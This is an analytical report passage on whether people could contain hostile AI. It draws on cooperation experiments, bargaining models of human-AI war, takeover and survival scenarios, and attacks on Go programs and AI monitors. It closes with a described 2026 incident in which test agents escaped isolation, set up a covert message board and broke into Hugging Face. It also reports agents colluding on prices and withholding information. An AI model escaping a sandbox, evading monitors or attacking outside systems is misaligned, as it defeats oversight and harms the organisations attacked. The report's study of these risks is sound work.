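The players in Milinski's game knew that €120 would be enough, but nobody knows how capable or widespread AI systems can become before people can no longer contain them. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how uncertainty about such a threshold affects cooperation, using 400 students in groups of ten.

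Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each to contribute to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

For other groups, a spinning wheel picked the threshold, somewhere between 100 and 200, after everyone had contributed. Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Including the usual €0.05 payment, each player gains €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group does best by contributing 200 chips. But the player who buys the chip gets back only €0.20. When the threshold is exactly 150, by contrast, a player whose 15 chips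 complete the total pays €6 and avoids a loss of €15.

| What the players did not know | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
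| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that did not know the threshold proposed more than groups that did, but gave about half as much. Four of those 20 groups gave enough to have some chance of escaping the loss, at most 20 percent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no damage. Two groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one player gave far less than pledged. Those groups had aimed for exactly 150 and left no margin, so their threshold task had in effect become a weakest-link task.

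More accurate information about the threshold might help, but probably only if it is very accurate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 135 and 165 or between 140 and 160, but 40 percent of groups did when it lay between 145 and 155.

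Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a ten-round game in which the warning came halfway through. They told groups of six that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In round six, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably.

In the experiments, cooperation collapsed because participants were unsure where the threshold was. A serious AI accident might therefore not bring people together, as some hope. It could convince doubters that the danger is real but leave them unsure how much further development would be too much.

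### How far students resemble states

These experiments are better evidence about what helps or hinders cooperation than about how often it succeeds. If five of ten groups in a treatment succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. The difference between 18 successes in 20 and none in 20 is much harder to attribute to chance.

States could be better or worse at cooperating than the student groups were. The students could not dispute the danger, because the experimenters had written it into the rules. None of them profited from a catastrophe or had to persuade voters or shareholders. A government, by contrast, might doubt that an AI is dangerous, or expect it to harm a rival first. Unlike a climate threshold, an uncooperative AI might also respond to negotiations by spreading doubts about the threat or offering one country favourable terms.

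On the other hand, states negotiate for years and can punish free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If losing trade costs a country more than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as others do. Similar penalties could make joint restraint on AI easier, though the parties would have to agree on them and enforce them before the danger became acute.

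### Bargaining between people and AI

The AI plays no part in these games. In reality it might resist or offer terms, and people would have to decide whether to accept them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers this choice by adapting a model that the political scientist James Fearon used to explain why states fight even though war is wasteful.

Goldstein assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. They could pool money in cryptocurrencies or vote online without needing a government of their own, and even poorly coordinated systems might fight a guerrilla war.

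Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 1 in total. A war would destroy a share $d$, and the winner would take the rest. If people win with probability $p$, they can expect $p(1-d)$ from war and the AI can expect $(1-p)(1-d)$. Both sides prefer a settlement that gives people a share $s$ if

$$p(1-d) < s < 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Both would prefer any settlement that gives people between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is always $d$ wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. Goldstein nevertheless gives three reasons why conflict between people and AI could become violent.

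Poor information can prevent a settlement. Each side decides based on its own estimate of its chances of winning, and if both are optimistic, there may be no settlement that both would accept. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the two sides can agree only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 125 percent (1/0.8 = 1.25). For example, they can still settle if people estimate their chances at 70 percent and the AI estimates its own at 50 percent, but not if the AI's estimate is 60 percent.

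Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree widely about their chances of winning, because benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory, no such war has happened, and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. He also expects people to be overconfident. A government that fully accepted the limited-threat claim would put its chance of winning near 100 percent. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, that government could reach no settlement with an AI that put its own chance above 25 percent. The government might be right about who would win and still bring about the war.

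Two sides that agree about their chances of winning a war may still fight if those chances are changing. Suppose people and an AI have resources worth 1 to divide this year and the same again next year. People have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, which would destroy a fifth of both years' resources and give the winner the rest. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to people. If they expect their chance to fall to 50 percent next year, a peaceful arrangement could give them up to 1 this year and 0.6 the next, so they have no reason to attack. But if they expect it to fall to 10 percent, the AI will insist on at least 0.72 next year, because it could expect that much from fighting then. People could get at most 1.28 over the two years, even if the AI gave up everything this year, so they do better to fight now. The AI could promise to be more generous next year, but nobody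 could enforce that promise.

AI capabilities have tended to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may increasingly help improve their successors. Containment often requires an AI to accept an off-switch. Goldstein thinks this would be particularly hard to bargain over, because accepting one would make the AI weaker and less able to enforce the rest of the agreement.

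Goldstein's remaining reason concerns keeping a war limited. Suppose each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should then hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

Human enemies often settle on limits without discussing them by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. A coastline is a natural place for an army to stop, and the first use of a nuclear weapon is an unmistakable step. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it is unclear which limits would stand out to both sides. Goldstein suggests giving them some of these things, such as territory, as well as capping the growth of their capabilities and measuring those capabilities better.

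The model explains well why a fight that nobody wants might happen. Its weakness for this report is that it treats humanity as a single party with one estimate and one offer, and so assumes that people will agree with each other. An AI might do better by making separate deals with rival states or companies, each of which would prefer not to be left out.

### Conflict without destruction

Even an AI that wins a conflict need not destroy the losers. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this possibility in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), as part of a wider account of how humanity might survive. They argue that AI systems and people are likely to compete for scarce resources and for control. They also expect companies to build AI workers that advance some people's interests at the expense of others'.

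In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that all this is equally true of nation-states. They pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but it doesn't follow that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. Showing that an AI would do so requires an account of how the conflict leads to destruction, and the fact that power is useful for almost any goal doesn't provide one. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he need not seek more money and influence regardless of the consequences. An AI might similarly want some power while also wanting to avoid violence or defer to people.

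In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues largely accept this point but see two differences. States restrain each other through deterrence, which works only between parties that can hurt each other, and people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, in which they think states themselves might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe. They add that an AI is more likely to seek power in destructive ways if people constantly replace it and frustrate its goals.

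Svarc is right that conflict alone does not mean that destruction will follow. But his reply gives little support to the claim that the threat is limited, because it makes safety depend on a powerful AI having no wish to harm people, rather than on people containing it.

### Four ways humanity might survive

Cappelen and colleagues divide the futures in which humanity survives AI into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, and in a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make AI that powerful. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, humanity survives either through alignment, because the AI's goals give it no reason to destroy people, or through oversight, because people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them.

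The authors treat the stories as successive layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Let $t$, $c$, $a$ and $o$ be the chances that the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. The chance that AI destroys humanity is then

$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-t)(1-c)(1-a)(1-o)$$

If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of working, the risk is 0.01 percent, and if each has a 10 percent chance, it is about 66 percent, or 6,561 times as high. Someone who gives the layers chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent, in that order, gets a risk of 21.6 percent. The paper doesn't claim to give the right figures. It argues that every layer faces serious difficulties, so nobody is entitled to 90 percent confidence in all four,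 and that the risk is probably at least 5 percent.

"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover an AI that governs people but leaves them much freedom in their private lives, so a low result would not by itself establish the limited-threat claim.

The four stories depend on human coordination to very different degrees.

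| Story | Need for human coordination | Main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | None | AI keeps improving, and large numbers of human-level systems might be enough |
| Cultural plateau | Very high, since a ban must hold worldwide | Developers are in a race, and each gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | Moderate, since every developer of a powerful system has to succeed | Competition for resources and control gives AI systems reasons for conflict |
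| Oversight | High, since people must be able to disable dangerous systems wherever they run | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up |

The limited-threat claim relies mostly on oversight, though a ban could be an alternative. Suppose someone gives every layer a 50 percent chance of working, then decides that people coordinate badly and lowers the chances for the cultural plateau and oversight to 10 percent each. Their estimate of the risk rises from 6.25 to about 20 percent, with no change in their assumptions about the machines.

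The chance that oversight succeeds is also easy to overestimate, because the formula requires that chance in a world where people have already failed to agree on a ban. Governments that could not agree on a ban would probably also find it hard to inspect each other's data centres.

Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends heavily on their time frame of a few thousand years. If safeguards have a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically each year, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving 2,000 years (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135), but about a 95 percent chance of surviving 50. A defender of the limited-threat claim could reasonably say that 50 years would be long enough to develop much better safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and danger would increase unevenly, so each new capability could bring a period in which existing safeguards didn't work.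 They also expect developers who have made one system safe to build a more powerful one.

They think accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban, but only if an AI clearly caused the accident and its developer could not simply fix the fault. A safeguard that prevents a small disaster may therefore also prevent the ban that would have averted a larger one. They recommend preparing to build support for a ban after an accident, but not causing one.

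Other critics question whether people would reach agreement even then. According to Cappelen and colleagues' response, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could cause enough social unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because unrest in Europe would do little to change policy in the United States or China, and countries without a ban would grow faster. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that some risks build up gradually, so no single year of development might look dangerous enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political difficulty, and it is a serious one for anyone who expects people to notice the danger in time.

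Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, makes the more basic objection that multiplying the four chances of failure gives only an upper limit on the risk if the four stories leave out other ways to survive. His example is a world in which many superhuman systems keep each other in check, much as Hanson describes, so that people survive without overseeing anything. He proposes combining this method with the more usual one of adding up the ways AI could destroy humanity, which gives a lower limit because it may also leave some out.

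Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story but doubt that they have missed much. If half of the powerful systems are aligned with people and all the systems bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might secure about half the available resources, which cautious people would prefer to an even chance of everything or nothing. But the systems might fight instead, and it might be easier for the hostile ones to destroy people than for the friendly ones to protect them. This kind of survival requires little human coordination but depends a good deal on luck in how the AI systems treat each other.

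### What no program can decide

Some writers have looked for a mathematical proof that containment is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

The proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Any program can be placed inside a larger one that runs it in isolation, so that it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if it stops. The larger program does harm exactly when the isolated one stops, so a perfect harm-checker could solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect harm-checker can exist.

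The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program, which is much less than the paper's title suggests. A checker that can answer "don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer. An engineer can prove that a simple thermostat program will only switch a heater on or off, even though no method could prove the equivalent for all programs. The same reasoning rules out a perfect virus detector, but imperfect ones stop many viruses.

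People also don't have to predict everything a program will do to contain it. An engineer can disconnect a computer from the network without knowing what the program would have done next. Strictly, the proof doesn't apply to real computers either, because their memory is finite. In principle, somebody could list every state such a machine can enter and see whether it ever stops, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is impractical.

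For the large models that companies now sell, a cautious checker would probably return "don't know" nearly every time. Companies could contain these models by refusing to run any that the checker had not approved, but they would then lose business to any competitor that ran unapproved models, which is again a collective action problem.

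## Experiments in which AI systems coordinate or face human opponents

Researchers can learn more about the AI systems that companies run from experiments than from proofs about every possible program. They can give several AI agents a joint task, or have people compete against a machine at a task it does better than they do.

### Conventions that nobody planned

People in one country shake hands and people in another bow, although nobody ever decided on either. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, develop conventions in the same unplanned way. They used a "naming game", which works as follows:

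1. A program picks two agents at random from a population.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in random order, along with a record of its last five encounters.
3. Each chooses a letter without knowing what the other will choose.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its record, and the program picks another pair.

Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so at the start each loses 35 points per encounter on average. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points but did not tell it that it belonged to a population.

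Populations of 24 agents settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, they did so by the fifteenth round, and the oldest model took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement, in about as many rounds.

No agent could have intended the population to agree, because none knew the population existed. It is hard to think of a clearer example of coordination without a shared intention. But the task was very easy. The agents could agree on any letter and gave up nothing by matching, so they never had the incentive to free ride that made so many groups fail in the climate games.

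The populations also developed preferences that their members lacked at the start. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 model began by choosing M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. By the third encounter their choices had shifted towards M, because they treated the two letters differently when their record was mixed. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M 85 percent of the time, whereas one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 percent of the time. These differences accumulated until the population favoured M, a bias that testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed.

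Once a population had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues tried to overturn the convention by adding agents that always chose the other one. When this committed minority was large enough, everyone else switched. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent. Among the language models it ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with.

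This could help containment, because people could plant their own agents in a group they wanted to redirect. But a hostile agent could do the same to a group that was serving people well. Either side would need to know which conventions were fragile, and nobody could learn that from one agent's behaviour. The experiment also used only one model per population, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

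### Higher prices without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied agents whose combined behaviour, unlike matching letters, harms other people. Two firms sold similar products, and each left its pricing to a separate agent. In each of 300 periods, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next period. They could not exchange messages. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that its competitor was a machine.

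Sales follow a standard economic formula. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$ for a product that costs €1 to make, the first firm sells

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The agents do not know the formula. It gives the following profits per period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
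|---|---|---|
| Both charge €1.47 | €22 | €22 |
| Both charge €1.92 | €34 | €34 |
| The first charges €1.66 and the second €1.92 | €41 | €20 |

The competitive price is €1.47, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge €1.92. Two separate firms would also like to charge that much, but each could then earn about €7 more for one period by undercutting the other. If the other firm retaliated by returning to the competitive price, both would earn about €12 less than before in each period of the price war. High prices can therefore survive without any agreement, as long as each firm expects the other to retaliate.

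The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Their prices depended a good deal on the wording of their instructions. Agents told that lower prices usually increase sales charged less than agents whose instructions repeated the emphasis on profit. Pairs of agents given the profit instructions earned close to monopoly profits.

On average, an agent cut or raised its price after its competitor did the same, as a strategy of reward and punishment requires. To find out whether the fear of a price war was keeping prices up, Fish and colleagues reset their simulations to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which shows that the notes influence its pricing. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report that their main findings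 also hold when the firms use different pricing algorithms, and with the much more capable GPT-5.2.

These results count against the premise that AI systems cannot combine enough power without shared intentions. The agents had no channel for forming a joint plan, yet together they took money from customers that neither could have taken alone. Unlike the agents in the naming game, they also kept this up even though each could have profited briefly by deviating.

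These customers could only buy less, though, and the premise concerns organised opposition. Real customers can complain to a competition authority, which can fine the firms or forbid them to use the software. The main experiment also involved only two firms, and collusion usually becomes harder as more firms join a market. An authority might still struggle to prove wrongdoing, because there are no secret meetings to uncover. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who has warned companies that they cannot excuse themselves by blaming the model. Holding companies responsible makes sense because owners are easier to punish than programs, but it only works on systems that have owners who obey the law.

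### Where agents fail to cooperate

Other experiments support the premise better, because they show AI agents cooperating badly even when they have every reason to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of one model in a simulated workplace and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. The researchers divided 100 pieces of information among the agents. Every agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. Sharing carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. A simple program that always asks, shares and submits finished work promptly would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

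None of the eight models came close to that in every respect, and some did very badly. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, the system answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the results for five of the models, as a share of what the simple program achieved.

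| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 percent | 99 percent | 89 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 percent | 91 percent | 80 percent |
| o3-mini | 50 percent | 17 percent | 92 percent |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 percent | 19 percent | 95 percent |
| o3 | 17 percent | 15 percent | 95 percent |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when it did not have to rely on other copies of itself to share information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The agents' private notes contained explicit reasoning about withholding it.

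That explanation fits o3-mini less well than o3. In the normal game, o3-mini answered about 95 percent of the requests it received, which does not suggest unwillingness to cooperate. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent only when the system began to send requests automatically, perhaps because the agents could not handle so many at once. The finding that more capable models do not cooperate better rests on only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

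Programming agents have similar trouble. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on real software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if the researchers could merge the two sets of changes and the result passed the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

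The messages reduced clashes between the two agents' changes but did not make the pairs more successful. Agents ignored direct questions, sent warnings too late and broke explicit promises about who would change which part of the code. Pairs rarely divided the work sensibly or negotiated over it. In Bratman's terms, most pairs had the same goal but failed to make their subplans mesh.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models from seven companies on problems in which two agents each saw different information. Pairs fell short of the upper bound set by a solo agent, and some agents made up facts that neither had stated. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews a 2025 study of seven popular systems for running teams of agents. These systems often performed only slightly better than a single agent. Poorly specified roles and tasks accounted for about 42 percent of the failures, and breakdowns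 between agents for about 37 percent.

The difficulty seems to be working out what a partner knows and plans. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites cooperative-game tests in which agents did well when the situation was clear to everyone but struggled when they had to reason about each other's minds. This would explain why agents that cannot divide up a programming job can still settle on a letter or a high price, which only requires each agent to respond to what it has already seen the others do.

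A complicated takeover would probably resemble the programming job more than the naming game, which gives some support to the limited-threat claim. But many harmful projects need little teamwork. If a thousand agents look for a way into a bank's computers, only one has to succeed, and the others don't need to know that it exists.

The failures also look easy to fix. Yadav and colleagues roughly doubled the performance of the less competent models by spelling out what to do, and a small bonus for sharing got the uncooperative ones to cooperate. All the models in the two experiments with detailed results date from 2025 or earlier, so they are already a poor guide to the newest systems. Poor cooperation between agents is an unreliable safeguard, because companies that sell teams of agents have strong commercial reasons to improve it and are trying to do so.

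### How people beat a superhuman Go program

The best evidence that people can defeat a machine more skilled than they are comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In 2022, researchers found a way to beat it almost every time.

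*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to defeat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query what KataGo would do in any position. The first attack caused KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained the program again, and it found a better attack.

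The new attack exploits KataGo's weakness in judging groups of stones that form a loop. The attacker builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the stones.

The attacking program won 97 percent of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs.

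Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anybody. Other players have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

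A machine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur would avoid. This is evidence against the idea that a more intelligent opponent must win. It also suggests an advantage of human cooperation, because once one team had published a way to exploit the weakness, anyone could learn it.

But Wang and colleagues found the weakness with the help of another AI, using about 14 percent as much computing power as went into training KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many strong players had practiced with it, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw. If people are to find a dangerous AI's blind spots this way, they will need other AI systems they can trust to help.

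### Whether the defences held

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it won none of its 50 games against one updated version. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against the same version at a higher setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the extra training that KataGo's developers had introduced. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. Attackers trained specifically against these defences beat all three.

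| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on rings, December 2023 version | 512 | 91 percent |
| Extra training on rings, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 percent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81 percent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 percent |
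| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78 percent |

The 91 percent came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. People find the ring easy to recognise, but the programs evidently did not.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that had won 81 percent of its games won only 4 percent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research for general readers, reports that another attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo searched more deeply.

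Repairing a known weakness also took much less computing power than finding one. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. A blind spot is therefore most useful for containment while it remains secret, because people who used one against an AI might not be able to use it again if the AI, or someone helping it, could retrain the system afterwards.

The same fragility is a problem for defences that use AI, such as a system that a company might run to monitor other AI systems and raise the alarm. If even a superhuman Go program has flaws that a weak opponent can exploit, the monitoring system probably has some too, and an uncooperative AI could search for them.

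### Marines in a cardboard box

People have also fooled machines without using computers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells a much-repeated story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* about the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military. DARPA was working on a system to detect approaching people. According to Business Insider, its team spent six days training the system with a group of Marines. The team then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected.

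Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, reports that the Marines needed just a day to work out how to beat the system. It had learned to recognise people walking, and the Marines did not look like that. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked along disguised as a tree with branches cut from a fir.

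HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* traces this anecdote to a source whom the book excerpt calls only "Phil". It is believable because detectors often fail on cases unlike their training examples. Landgrebe and Smith could cite it to illustrate their argument. But the detector was an early prototype that could not reason about why a box was moving or learn from the first Marine who got past it. Its engineers could have added boxes and branches to the training examples the next morning.

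The Marines also had the easier task, because they succeeded if any one of them got through (a best-shot task), while the robot had to detect all eight (a weakest-link task). People who want to contain an AI are often in the robot's position, since they have to block every way out and the AI needs to find only one they overlooked.

### An AI that won by making allies

Unlike the machines in the examples so far, Cicero, an AI system that Meta presented in 2022, recruited some of its human opponents. It played Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate in private before each move. Players rarely get far without persuading others to help, but no one has to keep a promise.

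Cicero combined a strategic module that chose its moves with a dialogue module that handled conversation, according to *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, an article from the University of Southern California. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, then wrote its own to advance its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once.

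Cicero's human allies moved their armies to help it, whether it shared an intention with them or, as a critic could say, only predicted and steered them. Arguing that AI systems cannot be true partners to people therefore does not show that they cannot get people's help.

The result is weaker evidence about whether people would unite against an AI. Diplomacy players start with no common cause and expect to ally with some rivals against others, so they had no particular reason to treat Cicero as a shared enemy. In a real emergency, people who knew they were dealing with a hostile machine might refuse its offers, although such a machine would have good reason not to identify itself. Cicero is also old by the standards of the field. Its designers had to build the strategic and conversational parts separately for a single game, whereas companies now sell general-purpose models that can both plan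 and converse. Experiments on persuasion test more directly how readily people follow such models' advice.

### What carries over to a real conflict

The Go researchers could try again after every loss. If each new version of a countermeasure has an independent 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 versions works exceeds 99 percent. People who fail to stop an AI may get another attempt if the AI has done little damage and has not learned too much from the first, but they cannot count on getting 50.

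People trying to contain an AI system may also lack a copy to practise on. The developer of a misbehaving model normally has its weights and can rehearse against it, which is more than the Go researchers could do. Outsiders may have no copy, and the developer may lack an accurate one if someone has retrained the escaped copies. When Wang and colleagues tested their attacking program against two Go programs it had never practised on, its win rate fell to 6 percent against one and 4 percent against the other. Pelrine did better with the same trick because he understood why it worked and could adapt it to a new opponent. A good explanation of an AI's weakness might therefore be more useful than a ready-made attack, particularly if the AI keeps changing.

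Games also exclude many actions that either side would take in a real conflict. KataGo could only place stones or pass, so it could not refuse to play, copy itself to another computer or bribe Pelrine to lose. Pelrine was not allowed to win by shutting KataGo down, which is the first thing most people would try against a dangerous machine. In the experiments with groups of agents, no one tried to shut down half of the agents in the middle of a task. Such an experiment would be better evidence about containment than another win at Go, especially if the people had to agree among themselves before acting.

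## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without permission

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their own tests had also attacked real organisations. These organisations had no warning, unlike the people in the laboratory experiments, who knew they were taking part. The incidents are therefore better evidence of whether AI systems can combine their efforts against people, and how soon people notice.

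### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

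The agents did share a service that supplied them with software, and they used it as a message board. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents getting online without permission |
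| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
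| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Without the attack on OpenAI, tracing the break-in might have taken longer, although Hugging Face also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach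 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### How the agents worked together

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the new message board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

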